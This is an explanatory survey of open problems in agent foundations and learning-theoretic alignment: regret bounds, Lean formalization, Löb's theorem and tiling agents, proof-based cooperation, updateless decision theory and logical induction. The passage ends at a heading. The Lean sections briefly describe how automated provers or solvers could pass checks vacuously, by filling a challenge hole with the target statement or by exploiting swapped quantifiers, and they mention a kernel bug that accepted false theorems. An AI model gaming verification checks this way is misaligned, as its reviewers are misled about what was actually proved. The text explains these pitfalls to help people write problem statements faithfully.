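# Formally stated open problems in agent foundations and learning-theoretic alignment

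## What makes an alignment problem ready for an automated prover

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. It studies agents in the abstract, where an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in the service of a goal, regardless of what it runs on. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out an early agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They asked how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical claims it has not had time to prove or disprove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They wanted formal answers because tests cannot cover situations that no designer has foreseen. Their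 model was computer chess, where somebody had to define checkmate and describe play as a search through a tree of moves before anyone could have good reason to trust a program. Nobody can build the whole tree, but describing it makes clear what practical programs are approximating.

Learning-theoretic alignment has a similar aim but starts from the mathematics of machine learning. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy describes the goal as a general theory of intelligent agents that can be used to prove, within a stated model, that a particular AI design is aligned. She compares such a proof to a security proof in cryptography, which holds only under its assumptions and does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Her starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity, updates on what it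 observes and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, it has no guarantee for the particular environment it is in, and its goals concern only its own observations. Much of the agenda is an attempt to fix these defects.

Alex Altair, in the essay *Agent foundations*, likens the field to the early theory of computation. Once researchers had a definition of computing that fitted the machines they wanted, they could prove theorems about computers before building any. Altair admits that agent foundations has not reached that stage, because its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, even though their methods are almost wholly mathematical. An automated prover (a program that searches for proofs) could therefore attempt some of the field's open questions today, but others have not yet been stated as definite claims.

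### Agents, environments and regret

Most of the examples in the table below use a machine with two arms, left and right. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. Learning theorists call such a machine a bandit.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| History | The actions and observations so far, in order | left, 0; left, 1; right, 1 |
| Policy | A rule that gives the next action, or a distribution over actions, from the history | Stay on an arm that has just paid, otherwise switch |
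| Environment | A rule that gives the next observation, or a distribution over observations, from the history of actions and observations | Left pays with probability 0.4 and right with 0.6, whatever has happened before |
| Prior | A probability distribution over possible environments, before the agent has observed anything | One half on the environment above, one half on its mirror image |
| Expected utility | The average of a numerical score over the histories that a policy may produce | If the score is the total payout, ten pulls of the right arm are worth 6 in the environment above and 5 under the prior |
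| Markov decision process | An environment with states, in which the chances of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action | A lift: the next floor depends on the present floor and the button, not on the route so far |
| Regret | The reward a learner loses compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for someone who knew the true environment | A learner who pulls left 20 times in 100 rounds loses 20 × 0.2 = 4 on average |
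| Realizable | Said of a learning problem in which the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses | The prior above covers arms that pay at rates 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.5 and 0.7 |

In symbols, let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards in successive rounds, and let E[μ, π] stand for the average over the histories that policy π produces in environment μ. The regret of π in μ after T rounds is

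Reg(π, μ, T) = max over π′ of E[μ, π′](r₁ + … + r_T) − E[μ, π](r₁ + … + r_T).

A regret bound is an upper bound on this number that holds for every environment in some class H. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the loss per round falls towards zero, which is a reasonable definition of learning. Kosoy wants such guarantees because an agent that maximises expected utility under its prior does well only on average over many possible worlds, and may do badly in the one it is actually in.

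Irreversible actions, or traps, can rule out useful regret bounds. Kosoy gives a pair of environments, to which we can add rewards of 0 and 1. In the first environment, action A leads permanently to a state with reward 1 per round, and action B leads permanently to a state with reward 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Over T rounds, a policy that starts with A with probability p has expected regret (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. For any p, at least one of these is T/2 or more, so no learner has a regret bound that grows more slowly than T on a class containing both environments.

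The other assumption that tends to fail is realizability, which requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. A working program cannot hold hypotheses as complicated as the world around it, especially when that world contains other agents like it. One response is to replace single distributions with credal sets, which are closed convex sets of distributions that leave some probabilities unspecified.

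### Four complexity classes

Complexity classes sort yes-or-no problems by the resources needed to solve them. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, such as whether a road map connects two towns. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, truth values that make a logical formula true certify that the formula can be true. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. For example, truth values that make a formula false certify that it is not true under all truth values. PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm decides with polynomial memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding who wins a two-player game of polynomial length, where the first player needs a move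 such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on to the end.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both of those lie inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of the four differ. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Kosoy notes that when an environment may contain traps, even approximating the policy with the highest expected utility is NP-hard, and that this holds even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

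### What a prover receives and returns

Learning theorists already have a working standard for a good open problem. The *Call for Open Problems* (2026) from the annual Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) asks authors to state the problem clearly, give its background, and report partial results and barriers, in four pages that a broad theoretical audience can follow. A problem that meets this standard is ready for people, who can fill in the conventions that the four pages leave out, but those conventions must be written out for software that checks formal proofs.

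Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A prover that works in Lean receives a file that imports a library, usually Mathlib, adds any further definitions the problem needs, and states a theorem with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, in place of a proof. The prover returns the file with `sorry` replaced by a proof. Lean expands that proof into a fully explicit form, and its core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of the logic, the definitions and the axioms. The standard axioms are `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (related elements become equal in a quotient) and `Classical.choice` (one may pick an element of any non-empty type). If a `sorry` remains anywhere in the argument, Lean lists it as an extra axiom, so nobody needs to read the proof to find it.

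*Validating a Lean Proof*, from the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive. Its strictest check uses a tool called *Comparator*, which takes a trusted challenge file and the prover's solution file. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated environment, then confirms that it proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only the permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel check.

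The kernel's checking deserves a good deal of trust, though the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the fix and says that checks through Comparator were not affected. Comparator can also run a second kernel alongside the official one. In Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones, as did several checkers written in other programming languages.

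A formal statement deserves less trust than a machine-checked proof of it. The kernel checks that the statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file, but not that it matches what the researcher meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean led by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports fixing 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. An audit of a sample of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, three were weaker than the intended claim, and seven had shifted slightly in meaning. Such errors can come from mistakes in translation, conventions the original text left unstated, or mistakes in the original text itself.

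*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains an example of the last sort. Near its end, it conjectures that, under certain conditions, an optimal policy determines the utility function behind it, up to a suitable equivalence. A reader asked whether the utility function could be changed somewhere far from anything the policy does. It can, because the policy remains optimal if the utility function is set to zero on every history that follows an action the policy never takes. The reply conceded that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". A prover could have found this disproof, which would have shown that the statement needed repair but left the question behind it open.

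### Three kinds of question, and a separate obstacle

A closed statement is a single mathematical claim, true or false, in which every term is defined. One example is the claim that no learner achieves regret below T/2 on both of Kosoy's trap environments. Closed statements are the easiest kind of problem to give an automated prover, because a proof and a disproof are equally good outcomes.

An existence problem asks for an object (an algorithm, a prior, a protocol) that meets conditions already stated precisely. Writing "there exists a learner such that" turns it into a closed statement, but `Classical.choice` allows a proof that such a learner exists without describing it. A learner in Lean is also, by default, any function from histories to actions, including uncomputable ones. Anyone who wants an algorithm has to include computability in the conditions, and running time if it matters.

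The alternative is to leave a hole in the file where the object should go. Lean's documentation for Comparator warns about this. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can fill the hole with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Every automatic check passes, so a reviewer also has to inspect the object.

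The main difficulty in a definition problem is finding the right definition, and until someone finds it there is no fixed claim to prove. For example, Soares and Fallenstein ask what induction problem an agent faces when its environment contains and computes the agent. Ray Solomonoff answered the corresponding question for an agent outside its environment in 1964 by making three choices: the possible worlds are all computable environments, simpler ones get more weight, and the score is success at predicting the next observation. Theorems followed once he had made these choices. The first choice fails for an agent inside its environment, because most programs do not contain the agent and nobody can say in general which ones do.

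Critics doubt that definitions of this kind will ever fit real agents. One commenter on Altair's essay argues that mathematics gives certainty only after somebody has shown that the model suits the problem, and asks why the theories are not tested against humans and current AI systems. Another replies that Turing machines and information theory came largely from thought. A proof assistant cannot settle this disagreement because it works from whatever definitions it is given, but a prover can still help check definitions in a small way. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* add small proven facts about each new definition, and if a fact everyone expected turns out not to hold, the definition is probably wrong.

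Any of these questions can be held up by a library gap, meaning definitions that are precise on paper but that nobody has yet written in a library such as Mathlib. Filling one takes work and skill, but no new idea about agents. Lean's formalization leaderboard, which collects hard problems with known solutions, is meant for problems that authors can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup", which gives a rough measure of a tolerable gap. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures keep 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks.

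### Two quantifiers in the wrong order

Here is how one might state in Lean that some learner has regret at most C√T on every hypothesis in H, where H contains all K-armed bandits:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- the chance that each arm pays 1
abbrev Hypothesis (K : ℕ) := Fin K → ℝ
-- arms pulled and their results, newest first
abbrev History (K : ℕ) := List (Fin K × Bool)
-- the next arm, given the history
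abbrev Learner (K : ℕ) := History K → Fin K

def H (K : ℕ) : Set (Hypothesis K) :=
  {m | ∀ a, 0 ≤ m a ∧ m a ≤ 1}

-- average total payout over the next n rounds
noncomputable def payout {K : ℕ} (L : Learner K)
    (m : Hypothesis K) : ℕ → History K → ℝ
  | 0, _ => 0
  | n + 1, h =>
      m (L h) * (1 + payout L m n ((L h, true) :: h)) +
      (1 - m (L h)) * payout L m n ((L h, false) :: h)

noncomputable def regret {K : ℕ} (L : Learner K)
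    (m : Hypothesis K) (T : ℕ) : ℝ :=
  T * (⨆ a, m a) - payout L m T []

theorem learnable (K : ℕ) (hK : 0 < K) :
    ∃ C : ℝ, ∃ L : Learner K, ∀ m ∈ H K, ∀ T : ℕ,
      regret L m T ≤ C * Real.sqrt T := by
  sorry
```

The file has to define six names of its own: `Hypothesis`, `History`, `Learner`, `H`, `payout` and `regret`. Everything else comes from Lean or Mathlib:

- the natural numbers ℕ and the real numbers ℝ
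- `Fin K`, the numbers below K, which here label the arms
- `Bool`, with its values `true` and `false`
- `List`, pairs (×), `Set` and membership (∈)
- the supremum ⨆, which picks out the best arm's rate
- `Real.sqrt`, arithmetic and the order relations

The letters C, K, L, T, m, a, n and h are variables, and `hK` is the assumption that there is at least one arm. Without it the theorem would be trivially false, since with no arms there is no learner. The gap is small because each pull has two outcomes and the averages reduce to a finite recursion. An environment with infinitely many possible observations, or a utility function over an infinite future, would require probability measures on histories and a longer file.

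The theorem is a real result about learning because it quantifies over the learner before the hypothesis, so one strategy has to work for every setting of the arms. Learning theorists know such strategies. The best possible rate is √T, because two arms whose chances differ by 1/√T take about T pulls to tell apart, and a learner that spends a fixed share of those pulls on the worse arm loses about T × 1/√T = √T.

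If the quantifiers are swapped, so that the statement reads "for every m in H there is a learner L", the learner may depend on the hypothesis. For each m, the learner that ignores its history and always pulls the best arm of m has zero regret, so the bound holds with C = 0. A prover would finish almost at once without having proved anything about learning. The same problem arises if the statement lets C depend on T. With C = √T, the bound becomes T, which no learner's regret can exceed when the reward in each round is at most 1.

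For Kosoy's two trap environments, swapping the quantifiers over learners and hypotheses changes whether the claim is true. If the learner is fixed first, the claim is false because T/2 outgrows C√T for any fixed C. If the hypothesis is fixed first, the claim is true because a learner that happens to open with the right action satisfies it.

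## Löb's theorem and agents that trust their successors

Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes this difficult for an agent that acts only on proofs.

Let T be a theory (a set of axioms with rules of inference) that includes Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves φ. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a number can encode such a string, so arithmetic can express claims about proofs. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of φ in T". Löb's argument needs three facts about □, known as the provability conditions:

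- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Löb's theorem states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. T therefore proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it also proves φ.

The derivation, which programmers have also checked in several proof assistants, starts from a self-referential sentence. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ".

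1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ), from the choice of L.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), from 1 by D1.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), from 2 by D2.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), from 3 by D2.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. T ⊢ □L → φ, from 6 and 7.
9. T ⊢ L, from 8 and the choice of L.
10. T ⊢ □L, from 9 by D1.
11. T ⊢ φ, from 8 and 10.

If φ is the false claim 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to "T is consistent". By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

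### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. They called this tiling because the design repeats from one generation to the next. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in a formal theory T that the action achieves its goal.

Suppose such an agent runs a dam to keep the valley dry, and is considering handing the controls to a faster successor that follows the same rule. Safe(b) denotes the statement "if the successor does b, the valley stays dry".

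1. The parent can read the successor's program, so T proves that the successor does b only if □Safe(b).
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs a proof that whatever the successor does is safe.
3. The obvious way to get from 1 to 2 is to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Safe(b) for every b, including opening all the gates in a storm.

A sound theory does not prove this, so the parent cannot approve a successor that is as careful as itself. The parent could still check a particular proof that the successor showed it, but it has no reason to accept proofs it has not seen. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the parent to have such a reason, under what they called the Vingean principle. This principle says that a parent should not have to predict its successor's actions, since a successor whose every action the parent could predict would hardly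 be more intelligent than the parent.

### Four ways round, and a paradox

A theory T trusts a theory S if, for every formula φ, T proves that φ(n) holds for every number n for which S proves φ(n). Löb's theorem stops a consistent theory from trusting itself, but not from trusting a weaker one. If T₀ is PA and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus axioms that express trust in Tₙ, an agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄. After five generations, however, the agent uses plain PA and cannot approve a successor. A chain that starts from an infinite ordinal also ends after finitely many generations, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

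The successors also get worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule. PA proves, for each height of hydra, that every strategy wins, but proving this for all heights at once requires a stronger system, such as PA plus trust in PA.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried an ascending chain, in which T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. The plain version is inconsistent because T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index turns a T₀ proof into a T₁ proof, and so it trusts itself. In their repair, Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, so is the repaired chain, and PA can prove the condition for any particular n but not for all n at once. However, T₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held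 for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that ZF is inconsistent. An agent with this theory can have endless successors, but it must believe a claim that almost every mathematician rejects.

Parametric polymorphism, another proposal from the same paper, adds to T a constant κ about which the theory can prove almost nothing. The resulting theory, T_κ, has extra axioms stating that if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. These axioms hold trivially when κ = 0. If they hold when κ = n, then everything T_κ proves is true when κ = n, which is what the axioms require when κ = n + 1. By induction, κ can be any natural number.

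In the dam example, the goal becomes "the valley stays dry for the next κ steps". If the successor proves this about an action, the parent can conclude that the valley stays dry for κ − 1 steps, provided κ > 0. Both agents use the same theory, so the chain need not end. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (2014) points out that such agents never learn anything about κ and can always tile, so no distant descendant would discover that κ had run out. But it is hard to say what κ represents to an agent that uses it, and the agent must replace a goal such as "dry for ever" with one whose deadline it does not know. The post also tried to extend the method to infinite ordinals, but its author later found an error in that part.

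Another approach uses probabilities. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a coherent assignment P of probabilities to sentences can contain almost exact knowledge of itself. Whenever a < P(φ) < b, P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". A sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1" shows why the inequalities must be strict. If P(G) were below 1, P would be certain that it was, and hence certain of G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) = 1, yet P is certain that P(G) is less than 1, though by less than any given positive fraction. No algorithm can compute P, and the 2013 paper did not supply an agent that acts on it. Logical inductors, which are computable and revise their probabilities for mathematical claims as they run, later achieved a similar kind of self-trust.

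Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also from 2013, shows a danger of making trust too easy. A sequence of agents, one for each moment, shares the goal that somebody presses a button at some time. Agent n presses it unless T proves that a later agent will. Let φ(n) be the claim that agent n or a later one presses, and suppose that T trusts itself. Then T proves that agent n either presses or holds back because φ(n + 1) has a proof, in which case φ(n + 1) is true. φ(n) holds in both cases, so T proves φ(n) for every n. Every agent therefore finds a proof that a later one will press, and no agent ever presses the button.

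With an ordinary consistent T, agent 0 presses at once. To prove that a later agent will press, T would have to prove that some claim has no proof in T, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The ascending chain is consistent but still vulnerable to the paradox, because each of its theories trusts the next. T_κ avoids the paradox because every statement it proves that does not mention κ is true.

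### Is the obstacle only about symbols?

One objection is that the obstacle comes from treating reasoning as symbol manipulation. Whether a logic is sound depends on how its formulas map onto the world, and no logic can prove facts about its own mapping. But any agent that acts on its proofs already assumes the mapping is correct. It could make the same assumption about proofs that another agent produces in the same logic, which would remove the obstacle.

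This may well describe how people rely on mathematics, but it does not yet specify a different agent. If the designer adds the assumption to the agent's axioms, the agent's logic changes from L to L′, which is L plus "L is sound". The agent can then trust successors that use L, but not successors that use L′, its own new logic. If the new axiom is instead "L, together with this axiom, is sound", Löb's theorem makes the logic inconsistent. If the designer leaves the assumption out of the axioms and changes nothing else, the agent runs the same program as before and still fails to approve its successor.

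The objection works for one generation, because the parent only needs to accept proofs in L, whatever else the successor assumes. But the parent used "L is sound" to approve its successor, and a successor that acts only on proofs in L cannot approve its own successor in the same way. The agent's rule for acting could change as well as its logic, so that part of the objection is correct, and the more recent work changes that rule.

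### Two programs that cooperate by proof

The same theorem can also produce trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Earlier work achieved cooperation using programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so changing a single character was enough to break it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if T proves that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects.

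Two FairBots, perhaps written by different programmers, might seem unable to cooperate because each must first prove that the other will. Let a be the statement "the first cooperates" and b the statement "the second cooperates". By the definitions of the two programs, T ⊢ a ↔ □b and T ⊢ b ↔ □a.

1. T ⊢ □(a and b) → (□a and □b), since a proof of both claims gives a proof of each.
2. T ⊢ (□a and □b) → (a and b), from the two programs.
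3. T ⊢ □(a and b) → (a and b), from 1 and 2.
4. T ⊢ a and b, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Here the sentence "if it has a proof, it is true" is harmless because the programs make it true by acting on the proof. If T is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when its opponent does.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. The same paper's PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove, in T plus "T is consistent", that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

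These programs search through all possible proofs, which no real program can do. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches and published a revised version in 2019. For any fixed k, a theory T can prove that φ is true if φ has a proof in T of at most k symbols, because checking every string of up to k symbols either finds a proof of φ or establishes that there is none. However, this argument can be exponentially long in k. Critch's theorem applies when one argument covers all large k at once. Let p(k) be a claim about k, and let f be a computable function. If T proves, for all large k, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then T proves p(k) for all large k. Roughly, f must grow faster than the length of a formal check on a proof whose length is proportional to log k.

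Two bounded FairBots cooperate once their limits on proof length are high enough. Each can show that its opponent will find a proof of k symbols without following the opponent's entire search, which would take far more than k symbols. This is possible because a single proof of fixed length covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k down. The two programs need not have the same code or the same limit, and Critch argues that such cooperation is therefore much more robust than a test for identical programs. Below the threshold they may fail to cooperate, which cannot happen with unlimited search.

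### Trust without proof

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) still studies agents that act on proofs. A program that accepts any successor it can prove safe fails to prove itself safe, but Payor shows that a small change to the rule lets the program trust itself.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof. Its agents maximise expected utility, and an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify it. Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning of this kind, but an agent can have other reasons to want to modify itself. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on what it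 sees refuses to pay after seeing heads, so before the toss it would want to modify itself so that it pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An agent that follows it evaluates each choice by its prior, as if it were still before the toss. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, picks an action for each observation o separately:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a),

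where π* is the agent's policy, u is its utility and E is the expectation under its prior. UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy at once.

Tiling is easy to prove for UDT 1.1 if, as Demski and colleagues assume, a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves identically without it. The two have equal value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles all the agent's decisions in advance, so there is no later decision to trust.

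UDT 1.0 does make separate decisions, but they can fail to fit together. Suppose an agent presses a button twice, remembering the rules but not its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases. The main theorem does so with five assumptions:

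- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Fixing a response is worth the same as only appearing to fix it and then giving that response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Given that the other response will come from the best pair of actions, the agent expects at least the value of that pair.
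- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best response to the other observation, taken alone, also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this produces.

Fairness implies that a self-modifying action is worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the best pair is worth no more than the best present action when the other response comes from that pair. The remaining two assumptions imply that the agent already expects a response from the best pair. The best ordinary action is therefore at least as good as any self-modification.

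The paper presents its results as sketches and identifies Faith in Joint Argmax as their weak spot. This condition is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. It comes close to violating the Vingean principle, because the parent no longer predicts the successor's action but still has to know its value. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, without constructing a prior that can handle them. An automated prover could check the algebra, but only after someone supplied that prior or listed the properties it needs.

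A follow-up manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the chess-move assumption. Its first theorem allows the agent to misjudge the value of the best pair by up to ε, and shows that the advantage of self-modification is then at most ε. The steps after the error neither cancel nor enlarge it. In the next setting, the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under the manuscript's assumptions, the average error tends to zero, and so does the average advantage the agent sees in self-modification.

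The most general version requires the agent to try every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, and each pair to keep the same average reward throughout. This excludes traps like Kosoy's, in which one wrong action changes all later rewards. The manuscript also claims that its learning condition is both necessary and sufficient, but the argument has a gap because it assumes that the agent keeps choosing a misjudged pair in a positive fraction of rounds. The agent might instead choose that pair less and less often.

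Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe another attempt at improvement, in which instances of a UDT agent communicate. The idea came from Scott Garrabrant, and Demski used the work to test how much Claude 4 could help flesh out a theorem.

### Three questions that remain

The broadest question is whether UDT 1.0 can tile when the agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as the world. Demski and colleagues start from a modified form of logical induction due to Sam Eisenstat and suggest further conditions, such as that the expectation of a sum should equal the sum of the expectations, and that confidence in a general claim should carry over to its instances. They conjecture that "some version of these assumptions" will give a tiling theorem. Nobody has specified that version, so this is a definition problem. It is also unclear what counts as an observation for an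 agent that learns by thinking. In *Coherent Care*, Demski adds that UDT needs a prior from somewhere, and asks which mathematical truths that prior should already contain.

Demski and colleagues also believe that "it should be possible to weaken Limited Self-Modification significantly", though not entirely, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change. This is currently a definition problem too. A narrower version, in which an action fixes two responses instead of one, is almost fully specified. Fairness extends to it directly, but someone still has to choose the right form of Faith in Joint Argmax for three observations. A further goal in *Tiling Without Omniscience* is a successor with its own system of beliefs, which would first require defining how one agent values another's decisions.

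The third question, also from *Tiling Without Omniscience*, is an existence problem: "Can one, by choice of policy, place the globally optimal regime into D"? A regime is a pair of observations. It belongs to D if the agent's best action at the first observation is an ordinary one, and if the action it takes there is the best ordinary reply to every possible action at the second. For a single pair of observations, the answer is no, and the button game is a counterexample. Green is the best reply to green and red is the best reply to red, so no action is best against both, whatever policy the agent chooses. A prover would find this counterexample quickly. The question stays open only if one restricts it to games in which some action is the best ordinary reply to every action at the second observation, or lets the agent's other choices alter the payoffs.

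## Logical induction and what is still unproved about it

FairBot's search for a proof that its opponent cooperates either succeeds or fails, but a program that runs out of time may still have good evidence that its opponent will probably cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives this as a case of logical uncertainty, which raises the question of how an agent should assign probabilities to claims it has neither proved nor refuted.

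Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, then every claim implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. One could apply the rule only after the agent has proved the implication, but that doesn't settle what probabilities it should assign before then.

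### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Their definition has four parts.

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains the claims proved by day n. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Let Γ be the theory whose theorems the process enumerates.

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂ and so on. On day n, Pₙ(φ) is the price, between $0 and $1, of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. This price is also the agent's probability for φ.

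A trader is a sequence of daily strategies, each specifying how many shares of each claim to buy or sell. These amounts must be continuous functions of the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficiently computable if some program outputs its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Continuity matters because claims can refer to the market. Let χ be the claim "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

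A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains with limited losses. To define this formally, let a world be an assignment of true or false to every claim that is consistent with "and", "or" and "not". On each day n, the trader's cash and shares have a value in each world where all the claims in Dₙ are true. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is called a logical inductor.

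Suppose a market prices both φ and its negation at $0.45. Buying one share of each costs $0.90 and pays exactly $1 in every world, even if nobody ever settles φ. If the prices stay there, a trader that repeats the purchase daily has made $0.10n after n days, and so exploits the market.

A slightly cleverer trader buys gₙ shares each of φ and ¬φ on day n, where gₙ = max(0, 1 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(¬φ)) is the amount by which the two prices fall short of 1. It earns gₙ² that day in every world. A logical inductor must therefore keep g₁² + g₂² + … finite, so the shortfall tends to zero. Prices of 0.45 and 0.45 can occur on only finitely many days, but the criterion does not limit how many. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices on any finite set of days are replaced with arbitrary ones.

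### Building the prices

For every deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion.

1. List the traders. No general test can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If no valid strategy has appeared by then, that trader makes no trade. Every efficient trader is on this list, and everything on the list is efficient.
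2. Limit their budgets. For the k-th trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that can never lose more than b dollars. It shrinks each trade so that the copy stays within budget in every world that Dₙ leaves open, and stops trading altogether once the original would have lost b. If the original never loses that much, the copy trades exactly as it does.
3. Combine them. The algorithm adds all the copies together, giving each a weight of 2^(−k−b). The total can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If some trader exploits the market, so does one of its copies. The combined trader makes at least a fixed fraction of that copy's gains, minus $2, so it exploits the market too.
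4. Find prices that defeat the combined trader. Take any list of prices, add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (or subtract the number it would sell), and cut the result off at 0 and 1. This is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some list of prices maps to itself. At those prices, the trader buys a claim only if it costs $1 and sells one only if its price is 0, and neither trade can make money in any world. For example, if the trader buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, the fixed point is 0.6, where it does not trade.
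5. Approximate those prices. They may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1. It does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

### What follows from the criterion

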